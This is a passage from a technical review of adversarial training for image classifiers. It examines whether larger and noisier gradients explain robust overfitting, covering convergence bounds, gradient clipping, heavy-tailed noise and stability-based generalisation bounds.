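Lee and colleagues measured which images account for the growth. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, and compared the 10,000 hardest with the 10,000 easiest. They used networks trained with budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and took the measurements after the learning-rate cut. The average length of the error vector was small for easy images at every budget, but grew markedly with the budget for hard images.

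They also compared clean and perturbed versions of the same images in a single adversarially trained network, and again found a larger difference for the hard images. This comparison is better controlled than one between networks, because the parameters are the same and only the perturbation differs. However, it covers only the error vectors, so it leaves out any effect on the logit gradients.

The reason is the shape of the sigmoid function σ, which turns the score of a two-class linear classifier into a probability. For an image at distance $d$ on the correct side of the decision boundary, the attack reduces the distance to $d-\epsilon$, and the error is $1-\sigma(d-\epsilon)$. With distances measured in units of the score and an attack budget of $\epsilon=1$, the attack raises the error of a hard image at $d=1$ from 0.27 to 0.50, but that of an easy image at $d=5$ only from 0.007 to 0.018.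 The easy image's error rises less because the sigmoid is nearly flat at that distance.

Lee and colleagues prove that, for such a classifier, the difference in gradient norm between a hard and an easy image is larger in adversarial training than in ordinary training if the budget is smaller than the average of the two distances. The example shows why, if we ignore the small change in input length. The difference between the two errors is 0.26 without an attack, 0.48 at a budget of 1 and 0.76 at a budget of 3, which is the average of the distances. Beyond that point, the hard image's error can hardly grow further while the easy image's error continues to rise, so the difference falls to 0.48 at a budget of 5. A strong enough attack therefore makes the gradient lengths more equal again. The falling ratio in the table may partly reflect this, as larger budgets turn more ordinary images into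 hard ones.

Random noise can produce large gradients even though it is not a worst-case perturbation. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026), training alternates between epochs of clean images and epochs of images with random noise. When a ResNet-50 was fine-tuned this way on ImageNet, the norm of its parameter gradient spiked in the noisy epochs, both with Gaussian noise and with impulse noise, which replaces individual pixel values. A vision transformer on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 showed similar spikes. These experiments extend the link between harder inputs and larger gradients to a large dataset and to a transformer. They do not measure the steady level that adversarial training would produce, because a network that has just spent an epoch on clean images is poorly adapted to noisy ones.

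### Jumps when the worst-case input changes

Any harder set of images would also produce longer error vectors. Adversarial training can also make the gradient jump, because the worst-case input depends on the parameters. Liu and colleagues bounded these jumps by splitting the change in the gradient into two parts.

Let $x_1$ be the worst-case version of an image at parameters $\theta$, and $x_2$ the worst-case version at $\theta+s$. Then

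$$\begin{aligned}\nabla_\theta L(x_2,\theta+s)-\nabla_\theta L(x_1,\theta)={}&\big[\nabla_\theta L(x_2,\theta+s)-\nabla_\theta L(x_2,\theta)\big]\\&+\big[\nabla_\theta L(x_2,\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(x_1,\theta)\big].\end{aligned}$$

In the first bracket, only the parameters change, so its norm is at most $C_\theta\|s\|$. In the second, only the image changes. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie within $\epsilon$ of the clean image, so they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart and the bracket's norm is at most $2\epsilon C_x$. Adding these gives the bound, $C_\theta\|s\|+2\epsilon C_x$. The second term reaches $2\epsilon C_x$ only if the worst-case input switches from one side of the permitted range to the other.

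That happens in the earlier one-parameter example, with the loss $\log(1+\exp(\theta x))$ and $x=1$, where the slope jumps from $(1-\epsilon)/2$ to $(1+\epsilon)/2$ at $\theta=0$. There, changing the input changes the slope by half as much, so $C_x=1/2$ and the jump of $\epsilon$ equals $2\epsilon C_x$ exactly.

For $\epsilon=0.6$, the slope is positive on both sides (0.2 and 0.8), so gradient descent moves left, crosses the kink once and keeps reducing the loss. For $\epsilon=1.2$, the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss falls towards $\theta=0$ from both sides. The attacker can reverse the sign of the input, so the model does best by ignoring the input. Liu and colleagues prove the same for linear classifiers with several classes. Above some budget, the optimal weights are all zero, so the classifier gives every image the same prediction.

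Gradient descent with a constant step size cannot settle at such a minimum. With $\epsilon=1.2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, a parameter at 0.05 jumps to −0.066, takes seven small steps back across zero and then jumps left again. The slope's magnitude never falls below about 0.1, even though the model has only one example and so no gradient variance.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analyse a version of this with many weights. In two-class logistic regression with label $y=\pm1$, the worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct class by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The loss on one example is therefore

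$$L=\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}=r\,\big(\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)-y\,x_j\big),$$

where $r$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class under attack. Each component of the gradient jumps by $2\epsilon r$ when its weight changes sign. If the input value $x_j$ is smaller in size than the budget, the gradient pushes $w_j$ towards zero from both sides, and a constant step keeps overshooting.

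Earlier work had shown that in ordinary logistic regression on separable data, the loss may fluctuate at first but eventually decreases at every step. Feng and Paudice prove that this need not happen in the adversarial version. For any number of steps $T$ above a threshold, they construct a dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss rises infinitely often. They use gradient descent on the full dataset, so sampling noise does not cause these increases.

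The construction is extreme because its only example has a single large input value and $16T^4$ tiny ones, so $T = 100$ steps require 1.6 billion weights. On any fixed dataset that a linear classifier can separate under attack, the loss still approaches zero, roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The theorem therefore shows that jumps can delay training without any gradient variance, but it does not quantify the delay in a realistic network.

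Liu and colleagues tested whether worst-case inputs switch in deep networks. They moved the parameters of trained CIFAR-10 networks by equal amounts in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found at the two points. The perturbations were nearly parallel for random directions, but much less similar along the direction in which the loss curves most. Adversarial examples can therefore change considerably within a small region of parameter space. However, robust error also rose sharply along that direction, so the experiment cannot distinguish a sudden switch from a rapid but continuous change.

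### Whether the gradients vanish at the end of training

When the loss is smooth, SGD with a suitable step size eventually brings the full gradient $\bar g$ close to zero. Liu and colleagues examined how the extra term alters this guarantee. They assumed unbiased mini-batch gradients with bounded variance and a constant step size of $1/(C_\theta\sqrt T)$ over $T$ updates. Their proof, carried through to the end, gives for a long enough run and any $\gamma>2$

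$$P\big(\|\bar g_\epsilon(\theta_t)\|>\gamma\,\epsilon\,C_x\big)<\frac{4}{(\gamma-2)^2},$$

where the probability is the share of updates with such a large gradient. The published theorem has $\gamma^2-2\gamma+4$ in the denominator, apparently through a slip in the final rearrangement. With $\gamma=10$, the full gradient exceeds $10\,\epsilon\,C_x$ in fewer than one update in sixteen.

At $\epsilon=0$, the threshold is zero for every $\gamma$, which recovers the ordinary result that the gradient vanishes. For $\epsilon>0$, the theorem allows gradients proportional in size to $\epsilon$. It gives only an upper bound on how often large gradients occur, so it does not prove that they persist. The one-parameter example with $\epsilon=1.2$ shows that they can persist.

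The proof also treats the expected norm of the mini-batch gradient as equal to the norm of the full gradient. Sampling noise makes the expected norm larger, so this approximation may make the gradients look better behaved than they are. A strict proof would need an additional term that grows with both the budget and the standard deviation of the mini-batch gradient. Jumps and variance would then reinforce each other instead of having separate effects.

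The theorem assumes that the network's gradients change smoothly when the input is fixed, which isn't true of ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues extend the bound to ReLU networks by adding constants for the jumps that the activations cause. Ordinary training therefore has some jumps too, and the adversarial term adds to them.

### Smaller gradients early, larger ones late

Liu and colleagues also measured gradients during training and found that a larger adversarial budget did not always produce larger gradients. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different budgets and recorded the norm of the mini-batch gradient during the first and last 2,000 updates. At the end of training, the norm was almost zero in ordinary training and increased with the budget. At the start, networks with a large budget had smaller gradients, moved away from their initial parameters more slowly and took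 longer to reduce their training error. Small convolutional networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, behaved in the same way during their first and last 500 updates.

The early slowness resembles the linear case, in which a large perturbation budget makes a constant classifier optimal. Networks start with small weights and nearly uniform predictions, and a strong attack cancels much of what they first learn. Training can fail in narrow ReLU networks if every unit in a layer outputs zero for every training image. No gradient then reaches the earlier layers, and the network keeps giving every training image the same output.

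These early results seem to contradict the higher norms that Dabouei and colleagues found in adversarial training, but the two teams measured different quantities. Liu and colleagues averaged the gradients and then took the norm, whereas μ is the mean norm of the per-example gradients. The two quantities differ most when the network has learned least. With ten equally frequent classes and uniform predictions, every error vector has length 0.95, yet the error vectors average to zero. If the logit gradients are also alike for all images, the mean gradient vanishes while the per-example gradients remain large. Early adversarial training may therefore have a large μ but a small $\|\bar g\|$, and so a high noise scale.

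The late results also have more than one possible explanation. Liu and colleagues interpret the persistent gradients as a sign that the network keeps jumping around in parameter space, as their theorem allows, but sampling noise could also produce them. With the average variance that Dabouei and colleagues measured at 8/255, noise alone would give the gradient of a 128-image batch a norm of about 1.2 ($\sqrt{185.2/128}$), even where the full gradient is zero. Measuring the gradient over the whole training set would separate the two causes, because it would remove the sampling noise but not the effect of the jumps.

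In both sets of measurements, gradients late in training are larger with adversarial training than with ordinary training, and the difference grows with the budget. The comparison may depend on the stage of training and the choice of norm, but averages over a whole run, such as those in the table, cannot show this.

### Other optimizers and architectures

Later studies cover a wider range of networks, but they rarely measure the same quantities. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) tracks gradient noise and loss curvature epoch by epoch in adversarial training with momentum SGD. It connects robust overfitting to changes in both after the learning rate is cut, so the period after the cut is a natural place to look for a link with generalisation.

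In 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues compared SGD with the adaptive optimizer AdamW and with Muon, which replaces the update of each weight matrix with one that has equal strength in all its principal directions. On an 18-layer residual network with the same learning rate of 0.01, SGD had the largest gradient norms, while Muon reduced the training loss fastest. Gradient size therefore depends on the optimizer as well as on the perturbed images, because an optimizer can lead the network to a region where gradients are large. The study did not repeat the comparison in ordinary training, and the same learning rate can produce steps of different sizes in different optimizers, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference is specific to adversarial training.

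Yan, Huang and colleagues also trained two sizes of vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They describe the gradients of adversarial training as highly variable, but they cite Dabouei and colleagues for this and don't measure the variance themselves. Feng and Paudice also included a vision transformer in their CIFAR-10 experiments, where they tracked sharpness instead of gradient norms.

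*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) does include a transformer on CIFAR-10, but it measures input gradients. It averages the lengths of these gradients within each mini-batch and reports how much that average varies between batches, relative to its typical size. The variation was 0.345 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, 0.268 for the convolutional network DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for ResNet-18. The paper uses this result to explain why its training method works less well on the transformer.

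The figures suggest that gradient lengths fluctuate more in transformers than in convolutional networks, but they bear only indirectly on the premise. The correlation between input gradients and parameter gradients applies within one network, not between architectures, and averaging the gradients' lengths discards their directions, on which σ² depends. These studies do not show whether adversarial training raises the variance of the parameter gradients in transformers or on ImageNet, as it does in the small convolutional networks studied in 2022.

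## Whether noisy gradients hinder SGD, and whether that would widen the gap

The second premise is that larger and more variable gradients harm momentum SGD. Dabouei and colleagues argue this from convergence theory, which describes how fast an optimizer can improve its training objective. The theory does not cover performance on new images, so the argument needs another step to explain the generalisation gap.

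### What the convergence bounds limit

Dabouei and colleagues compare guarantees for three optimizers. The guarantee for momentum SGD worsens in proportion to the gradient variance σ². The guarantee for SNGM, which divides each mini-batch gradient by its length to keep only its direction, worsens in proportion to σ. The guarantee for ENGM, their own optimizer, depends on the clipping threshold α, the maximum length allowed for a per-example gradient, and not on the variance. They conclude that momentum SGD is a poor choice when the variance is high, because an average of conflicting gradients suits only some of the images in a batch.

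The role of the variance is easiest to see for SGD without momentum. Let $f$ be the average training loss under attack, and suppose that its gradient changes at most $C_\theta$ times as fast as the parameters. With a learning rate $\eta$ of at most $1/C_\theta$, one update gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(\theta_{t+1})\le f(\theta_t)-\frac{\eta}{2}\|\bar g_t\|^2+\frac{\eta^2C_\theta\sigma^2}{2B}.$$

The middle term is the progress from following the full gradient, and the last is the damage from noise in a batch of $B$ images. Adding up $T$ updates and rearranging gives

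$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\bar g_t\|^2\le\frac{2\Delta}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta\,C_\theta\,\sigma^2}{B},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the initial loss and the lowest possible one. Longer training removes the first term. The second remains unless the learning rate falls or the batch grows.

The bound limits the squared length of the full training gradient, averaged over the run. A small gradient does not guarantee a low training loss, because a non-convex loss can also be flat where it is high. The bound is only an upper limit, so a larger σ² allows slow training but does not prove that it occurs. It also assumes that the variance stays below σ² at all parameter values and that the gradient changes smoothly. Jumps in the gradient during adversarial training can violate the smoothness assumption.

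The contrast between σ² and σ is also smaller than it looks. For normalised SGD without momentum, a similar calculation gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|\bar g_t\|\le\frac{\Delta}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta\,C_\theta}{2}+\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt B}.$$

The SNGM bound limits the norm of the gradient, whereas the SGD bound limits its square. The square root of SGD's noise term is $\sigma\sqrt{\eta C_\theta/B}$, which is also proportional to σ. SGD has an advantage because its noise term shrinks with the learning rate, while SNGM's term, $2\sigma/\sqrt B$, does not. Averaging the gradients of many batches before normalising can remove that term, but SNGM normalises each batch's gradient before averaging.

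Gradient variance slows training in the worst case, whatever the optimizer. Liu (2026), in *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, cites a lower bound on the number of stochastic gradients that any algorithm needs to reduce the full gradient to a small length τ. When the variance is finite, this bound grows in proportion to $\Delta C_\theta\sigma^2/\tau^4$. Dabouei and colleagues measured 57 per cent higher variance at a budget of 8/255 than in ordinary training, so the bound would also rise by 57 per cent if nothing else changed. This is fair support for the second premise, but the increase is modest, and the bound applies to clipping as much as to plain SGD.

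### Clipping and heavy-tailed noise

ENGM multiplies each per-example gradient by $\min(\alpha/\|g_i\|,1)$ before averaging, so none is longer than $\alpha$. Dabouei and colleagues prove that this limits the variance to $4\alpha^2$, but the limit can be tightened to $\alpha^2$ because the variance never exceeds the mean squared length. At their preferred threshold, $\alpha = 5$, the variance is therefore at most 25, compared with the 185.2 they measured for unclipped gradients.

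Clipping also changes the average gradient, which complicates the claim that ENGM converges at a rate independent of the variance. Suppose there are ten training examples and one parameter θ. Nine examples have the loss $\theta^2/2$ and the tenth has $(\theta-10)^2/2$, so the average loss is lowest at θ = 1. With a threshold of 1, the clipped gradients cancel at θ = 0.11, where the full gradient is still −0.89. With a threshold of 0.1, they cancel at θ = 0.011, where the full gradient is −0.99. Lowering the threshold α reduces the variance but moves the point where the clipped gradients cancel further from the minimum of the training loss.

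A guarantee that depends only on α therefore cannot mean that ENGM minimises the original objective at every threshold. Dabouei and colleagues found that very small thresholds reduced both clean and robust accuracy, which they compare to the effect of a very small learning rate. In the ten-example case, clipping mainly reduces the influence of the one example that disagrees with the rest. An improvement under ENGM could therefore come from less noise or from less weight on unusual images.

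Clipping and normalisation have a clearer theoretical advantage when the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning very large deviations are common enough to make the variance infinite. Theorists then assume only that the average of the deviation raised to some power $p$ between 1 and 2 is finite, where $p=2$ is ordinary finite variance. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* that SGD can diverge when $p<2$. Clipped SGD and normalised SGD with momentum still converge. After $T$ steps, the length of the full gradient falls in proportion to $T^{-(p-1)/(3p-2)}$, a rate that no algorithm can improve on in general.

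At $p=2$ the exponent is −1/4, so halving the gradient takes 16 times as many updates. At $p=1.5$ it is −1/5, and halving takes 32 times as many. Achieving these rates requires knowing $p$ and other properties of the problem in advance. Otherwise, the guarantee for normalised SGD at $p=1.5$ weakens to an exponent of −1/6. Liu proves that AdaGrad, an early adaptive optimizer, also converges without clipping if $p$ exceeds 4/3, but with an exponent of only −1/12 at $p=1.5$. At $p=2$, all these methods have the same rate as SGD, $T^{-1/4}$.

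Heavy-tailed theory is therefore a good argument for clipping only if adversarial gradients have heavy tails. On a fixed training set, the variance at any given parameters is finite, so infinite variance can only approximate the effect of a few very large gradients. Yu and colleagues note that gradient noise is usually more concentrated in computer vision than in language modelling, so sign-based optimizers have less of an advantage there. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether SGD noise has heavy tails. The 2022 measurements give no sign that adversarial training makes the tails heavier, since σ²/μ² fell as the budget grew.

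An optimizer that the theory favours may shrink the training gradient faster without making the network more robust, as Yan and Huang's warning about adaptive optimizers suggests.

### How much the noise costs in an exact model

In a simple model, the harm from noise can be calculated exactly. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (July 2026) analyses SGD for linear regression when an attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to δ. Each update uses a new random example. As the number of input dimensions grows, the path of SGD approaches a predictable curve. One part of this curve comes from the full gradient and another from the noise.

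The variance of the noise is proportional to the adversarial risk, the expected loss under attack. In ordinary regression without errors in the labels, the risk can fall to zero and the noise with it, so SGD can reach the minimiser at a constant learning rate. An attacker keeps the risk above zero even at the best possible weights, so the noise persists and no constant learning rate guarantees that every update brings the weights closer to the minimiser.

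The paper's equations also give the size of the effect if training settles down, as it does in the paper's simulations. The table shows the solution for inputs with equal variance in every direction and true weights of length 1. The learning rate of 0.5 is a quarter of the largest stable value in ordinary training. In this model, adversarial training has the same average effect as ridge regression, which shrinks the weights by penalising their squared length. The last two columns give the strength of that penalty.

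| δ | Lowest possible adversarial risk | Risk at learning rate 0.5 | Ridge penalty at the minimum | Ridge penalty at learning rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 2.72 | 1.37 |

Noise raises the adversarial risk by about a third in all three cases, whereas ordinary training would end with a risk of zero. A lower learning rate removes most of this increase. At δ = 1, cutting the rate from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the risk from 0.60 to 0.46, close to the minimum of 0.45.

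The noise also changes which solution SGD reaches. It more than doubles the ridge penalty at δ = 0.9 and halves it at δ = 1.1, so it can either increase or decrease regularisation. The model supports the second premise, at least for a constant learning rate. It cannot be used to test the third, because SGD never uses an example twice, which leaves no fixed training set and therefore no generalisation gap.

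### Delay without any variance

Feng and Paudice use a single example to show that adversarial training can also be slow when the gradients have no variance. For a run of $T$ steps, the example has one input value of 2 and $q^2$ values of $1/q$, with $q=4T^2$. The attacker's budget $c$ is below 2, so the model can classify the example correctly under attack using the large value alone. The other values are far smaller than $c$, so the attacker can reverse their signs, and the best weight for each is zero.

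With $T=100$ and $c=1$, there are 1.6 billion tiny values of 0.000025 each. All weights start at zero, and the first step moves the large input's weight to η and the weight on each tiny value to η/80,000. These small weights add up to 20,000η, and the attack lowers the score of the correct class by $c$ times that sum. The large input raises the score by only about η after the attack.

The next step pushes the small weights back towards zero, but it is so long relative to their size that they end up well below zero, and the following step pushes them up again. Each time they change sign, their part of the gradient jumps. Feng and Paudice show that, for large enough learning rates, the large input can add at most 4ηT to the score within $T$ steps, while the small inputs subtract at least $\eta cT^2/2$. In the example, these bounds are 400η and 5,000η.

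A smaller learning rate shrinks both amounts together, so it does not let the large input catch up. With an extremely small rate, the weights barely move and the loss stays near its starting value of ln 2, about 0.69. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, earlier work found that a suitably large learning rate can speed up training, making the loss after $T$ steps roughly proportional to $1/T^2$ instead of $1/T$.

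The gradient norm in this example reaches about 40,000, but the gradient has zero variance because there is only one training example. The delay comes from the jumps, which the many small weights amplify. Clipping would not clearly help, because with a single training example it only shortens the step. If jumps also slow the training of deep networks, an optimizer designed to reduce variance would not address that cause.

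### From slow optimisation to the gap

Suppose that noise or jumps do hinder the optimizer. The effect on test performance depends on which part of the test loss they increase. Write $R(\theta)$ for the expected adversarial loss on new images and $\hat R(\theta)$ for the average on the training images. Let $\theta_T$ be the parameters at the end of training, $\hat\theta$ those with the lowest training loss and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss. Then

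$$R(\theta_T)-R(\theta^*)=\underbrace{R(\theta_T)-\hat R(\theta_T)}_{\text{generalisation error}}+\underbrace{\hat R(\theta_T)-\hat R(\hat\theta)}_{\text{optimisation error}}+\underbrace{\hat R(\hat\theta)-R(\theta^*)}_{\text{at most zero on average}}.$$

The last term is at most zero on average because $\hat\theta$ fits the training images at least as well as $\theta^*$ does. Convergence theory concerns the optimisation error, although for deep networks it bounds only the gradient, not the loss. The gap is the generalisation error, measured here in loss instead of accuracy.

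An optimiser that makes slow progress leaves a larger optimisation error, but this does not by itself widen the gap. For example, an untrained network choosing among ten classes is right about 10 per cent of the time on both training and test images, so its gap is close to zero. A better optimiser could widen the gap by fitting the training images more closely.

The networks with the largest gaps also show little sign of poor optimisation. Xiao's VGG-19, with a gap of almost 59 points, misclassified only 0.02 per cent of the perturbed training images, so better optimisation could have lowered its training error by at most 0.02 points. Its cross-entropy loss might still have fallen further, but momentum SGD clearly did not prevent the network from fitting its training set. Dabouei and colleagues compare their optimisers by accuracy on test images, which does not separate training error from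 the generalisation gap.

Slow optimisation could still widen the gap after a network classifies every training image correctly. Further training can increase the margin, the distance between the images and the decision boundary, and a larger margin may reduce the error on new images. A hindered optimiser would stop with a smaller margin and perhaps a higher test error, although its training error would still be zero.

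The linear theory gives this idea some support. Feng and Paudice prove that, on a dataset that a linear classifier can separate under attack, gradient descent eventually points the weights in the direction with the largest robust margin, whatever the constant learning rate. But convergence can be very slow. On one dataset of two examples, the distance to the final direction is close to $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ when the number of steps $t$ is large. This expression falls only from 0.33 at 100 steps to 0.19 at a million, so the speed of optimisation could matter in any realistic run.

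Deep networks do not follow this pattern, at least late in training. If they stopped with margins that were too small, longer training should improve robust test accuracy. Rice and colleagues found that it usually made it worse, even as training error continued to fall. If hindered optimisation contributes to robust overfitting, it must do so by leading the network to a different solution, and the convergence bounds do not describe which solution an optimizer reaches. (Stability bounds, which the next section covers, link gradients to the gap by another route.)

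### The timing of robust overfitting

Robust overfitting usually begins just after the first cut in the learning rate, when the noise in the parameter updates drops sharply. The random part of a typical SGD update has length $\eta\sigma/\sqrt B$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$, a batch size of $B = 128$ and the average variance of $\sigma^2 = 185.2$ measured at 8/255, this length is 0.12. If the learning rate falls to 0.01 and the variance doubles, it is 0.017, a seventh of the earlier value. Momentum multiplies both figures by the same factor. The variance would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel the tenfold cut in the learning rate.

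Measuring each update relative to the size of the weights does not change the conclusion. Weight decay can shrink the weights after the learning rate is cut, which makes an update of a given length matter more, but in the 2022 experiment this could increase the effect by a factor of at most about 1.6. The noise term in the SGD bound also falls after the cut, to a fifth if the variance doubles. If noise in the updates caused robust overfitting, the worst period should therefore come before the cut. But Rice's Wide ResNet performed best shortly after the cut, and the SVHN run that overfitted before any cut had started at a low learning rate.

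Test error was low just after the cut, which shows that the network could still reach a good solution. This makes it hard to argue that earlier noise had already led it to a poor region.

The best reply is based on the unequal influence of training images rather than on random noise. If 120 images in a batch have gradients of length 2 and eight hard images have gradients of length 30, these eight supply half of the total length, 240 out of 480. Cutting the learning rate shrinks every contribution by the same factor, so their share stays the same. Clipping each image's gradient to a maximum length of 5 reduces their share to 40 out of 280, or 14 per cent. Before the learning rate is cut, large steps may prevent the network from fitting the hard images individually. After the cut, it can fit them closely, including those that are mislabelled or too unusual to help it classify new images.

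Dabouei and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe ENGM as a way to stop large gradients from dominating the update. They also suspect that strong weight decay helps momentum SGD by limiting the bias towards images with large gradients. With ENGM, robust test accuracy did not fall after the cut, which is what this account would predict.

The reply still links gradients to overfitting, but it drops the second premise, that SGD has trouble optimising. In this account, SGD fits the hard images too well, and a high σ² is mainly a sign that such images are present.

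### The case that noise helps

Research on ordinary training often treats SGD noise as beneficial. For small learning rates, Huang and Deng describe SGD as descent along the full gradient plus random motion whose strength depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. The noise tends to be strongest in directions where the loss curves steeply, so it can push the parameters out of narrow minima and let them settle in broader ones, which many researchers associate with better generalisation. A lower learning rate weakens this effect, and the parameters stay close to where they are.

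A second argument concerns the finite size of each step. Gradient descent on the full training set approximately follows a smooth path on a modified loss, which is the original loss plus $\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2$. Smith and colleagues derived a version for mini-batches in 2021. If SGD goes through the training set in random order as $m$ batches with gradients $G_1,\dots,G_m$, the modified loss is on average

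$$\tilde L(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|G_k\|^2\approx L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\Big(\|\bar g\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{B}\Big).$$

The second form follows from the relation between the mini-batch gradient and the variance. SGD therefore behaves as though it had a penalty on gradient variance.

Two batches are enough to show where the penalty comes from. After a step on the first batch, SGD computes the gradient of the second at slightly different parameters. This changes the second step by $\eta^2H_2G_1$, where $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the second batch's loss. Averaged over the two possible orders, the extra movement is

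$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,(H_2G_1+H_1G_2)=\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla(G_1\cdot G_2).$$

It points towards parameters at which the two batches have more similar gradients, which is where the variance tends to be low.

On this view, solutions with high variance may well generalise badly, but SGD noise steers the network away from them. The penalty multiplies the variance by $\eta/4B$, so cutting the learning rate tenfold makes this coefficient ten times smaller. With the figures used above, the variance part of the penalty falls from 0.036 to 0.007 even if the variance doubles. Weaker regularisation could then explain the rise in variance that Dabouei and colleagues saw after the cut. This would also fit the timing of robust overfitting, although many other things change when the learning rate falls.

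The penalty applies only partly to adversarial training. When an image has a single worst-case perturbation, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at that perturbed image, so the first derivatives exist. The derivation also requires second derivatives, which do not exist where the worst-case input switches and the gradient jumps. It further assumes small steps, and a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum may be too large for it to be accurate. Even where the formula holds, it does not prove that lower gradient variance improves robustness on new images.

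Changing the batch size after the learning-rate cut could distinguish between the competing explanations of robust overfitting. Quadrupling the batch, while keeping the learning rate and number of updates the same, would halve the random part of each update without changing the full gradient or the relative influence of hard images. Robust overfitting should become milder if noise causes it and more severe if noise limits it. If the unequal influence of hard images is responsible, the larger batch should make little difference.

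## Generalisation bounds that contain the gradient's size or variance

Stability theory bounds the generalisation gap, and the size of the gradients appears explicitly in its bounds. Convergence theory is only indirectly relevant to the gap because it bounds the optimisation error.

### Two training sets that differ in one example

A training algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example can change the resulting network's loss on any example by only a small amount. To see why this limits the gap, take a training set $S$ of $n$ examples and replace its $i$-th example, $z_i$, with a fresh one to get $S^{(i)}$. A network trained on $S^{(i)}$ has never seen $z_i$, so on average its loss on $z_i$ equals the loss on new data. A network trained on $S$ has seen $z_i$, and its loss on $z_i$, averaged over all $i$, is the training loss. With $\ell(\theta;z)$ for the loss on one example,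 the expected gap is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta_S)-\hat R(\theta_S)\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_{S^{(i)}};z_i)-\ell(\theta_S;z_i)\big].$$

If no replacement changes the expected loss by more than some amount, the gap cannot exceed that amount either.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, calculated this amount for SGD. They compare two runs with the same starting point and the same random choices, on training sets that differ in one example. In this section, $L$ stands for the largest norm that any per-example gradient can have, at any parameters. The argument has four steps:

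1. Both runs start from the same parameters, so the distance between them is zero.
2. At most updates, both runs draw the same example. If the loss is convex in the parameters and its gradient changes smoothly, a small enough step on a shared example never moves the runs further apart.
3. With probability $1/n$, the runs draw the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most $\eta_tL$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, so the distance grows by at most $2\eta_tL$.
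4. The expected distance therefore grows by at most $2\eta_tL/n$ per update. Moving the parameters by some distance changes the loss by at most $L$ times that distance.

Adding up $T$ updates gives

$$\text{gap}\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

The batch size makes no difference. A batch of $B$ images is $B$ times as likely as a batch of one to include the differing example, but averaging divides that example's effect by $B$.

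Doubling the largest gradient norm, $L$, quadruples the bound, because $L$ affects both how far the runs drift apart and how much that drift changes the loss. In the usual 200-epoch CIFAR-10 schedule, the learning rates of all updates add up to about 4,100, which gives a bound of 0.16 for $L=1$ and 16 for $L=10$. For comparison, random guessing among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of 2.3.

Hardt and colleagues point out that clipping gradients directly limits $L$. For per-example clipping, this argument is more direct than the convergence bounds, but it has two weak points. First, clipping caps the drift in step 3, but the loss in step 4 can still change as fast as its unclipped gradient allows. Second, step 2 relies on the gradients of a convex loss, and clipped gradients need not be the gradients of any loss. The proof covers SGD without momentum, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent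 with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses SGD with momentum.

Deep networks have non-convex losses, for which step 2 fails. A shared example can then multiply the distance by up to $1+\eta_tC_\theta$, where $C_\theta$ again limits how fast the gradient changes with the parameters. For $C_\theta=1$ and a constant learning rate of 0.1, this factor compounds to about $10^{16}$ in one epoch. Hardt and colleagues prevent this growth by letting the learning rate fall as $c/t$. They also use the fact that the runs stay identical until the differing example first appears, by which time the steps are usually small. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $cC_\theta=1$, their bound is $2L\sqrt{2cT}/(n-1)$, which is proportional to $L$ instead of $L^2$. Practical training keeps the learning rate at 0.1 for about 39,000 updates, so it does not meet the $c/t$ condition.

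### What gradient jumps add

In adversarial training, step 2 can fail even for a convex loss, because the worst-case input for the same training image may differ between the two runs. An update on that image can then move the two runs' weights further apart.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, determined how much harm such jumps can do in general. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the runs, and let $g$ and $g'$ be their gradients on a shared example. After one update,

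$$\delta_{t+1}^2=\delta_t^2-2\eta\,\langle g-g',\,\theta_t-\theta_t'\rangle+\eta^2\|g-g'\|^2\le\delta_t^2+4\eta^2L^2.$$

Convexity ensures that the middle term never increases the distance. After $T$ updates, shared examples can therefore have moved the runs at most $2\eta L\sqrt T$ apart. With $L=1$, a learning rate of 0.01 and 39,000 updates, this bound is about 4, whereas the differing example contributes at most about 0.03. Bassily and colleagues construct losses for which the distance grows at this rate, so no better general bound of this kind is possible.

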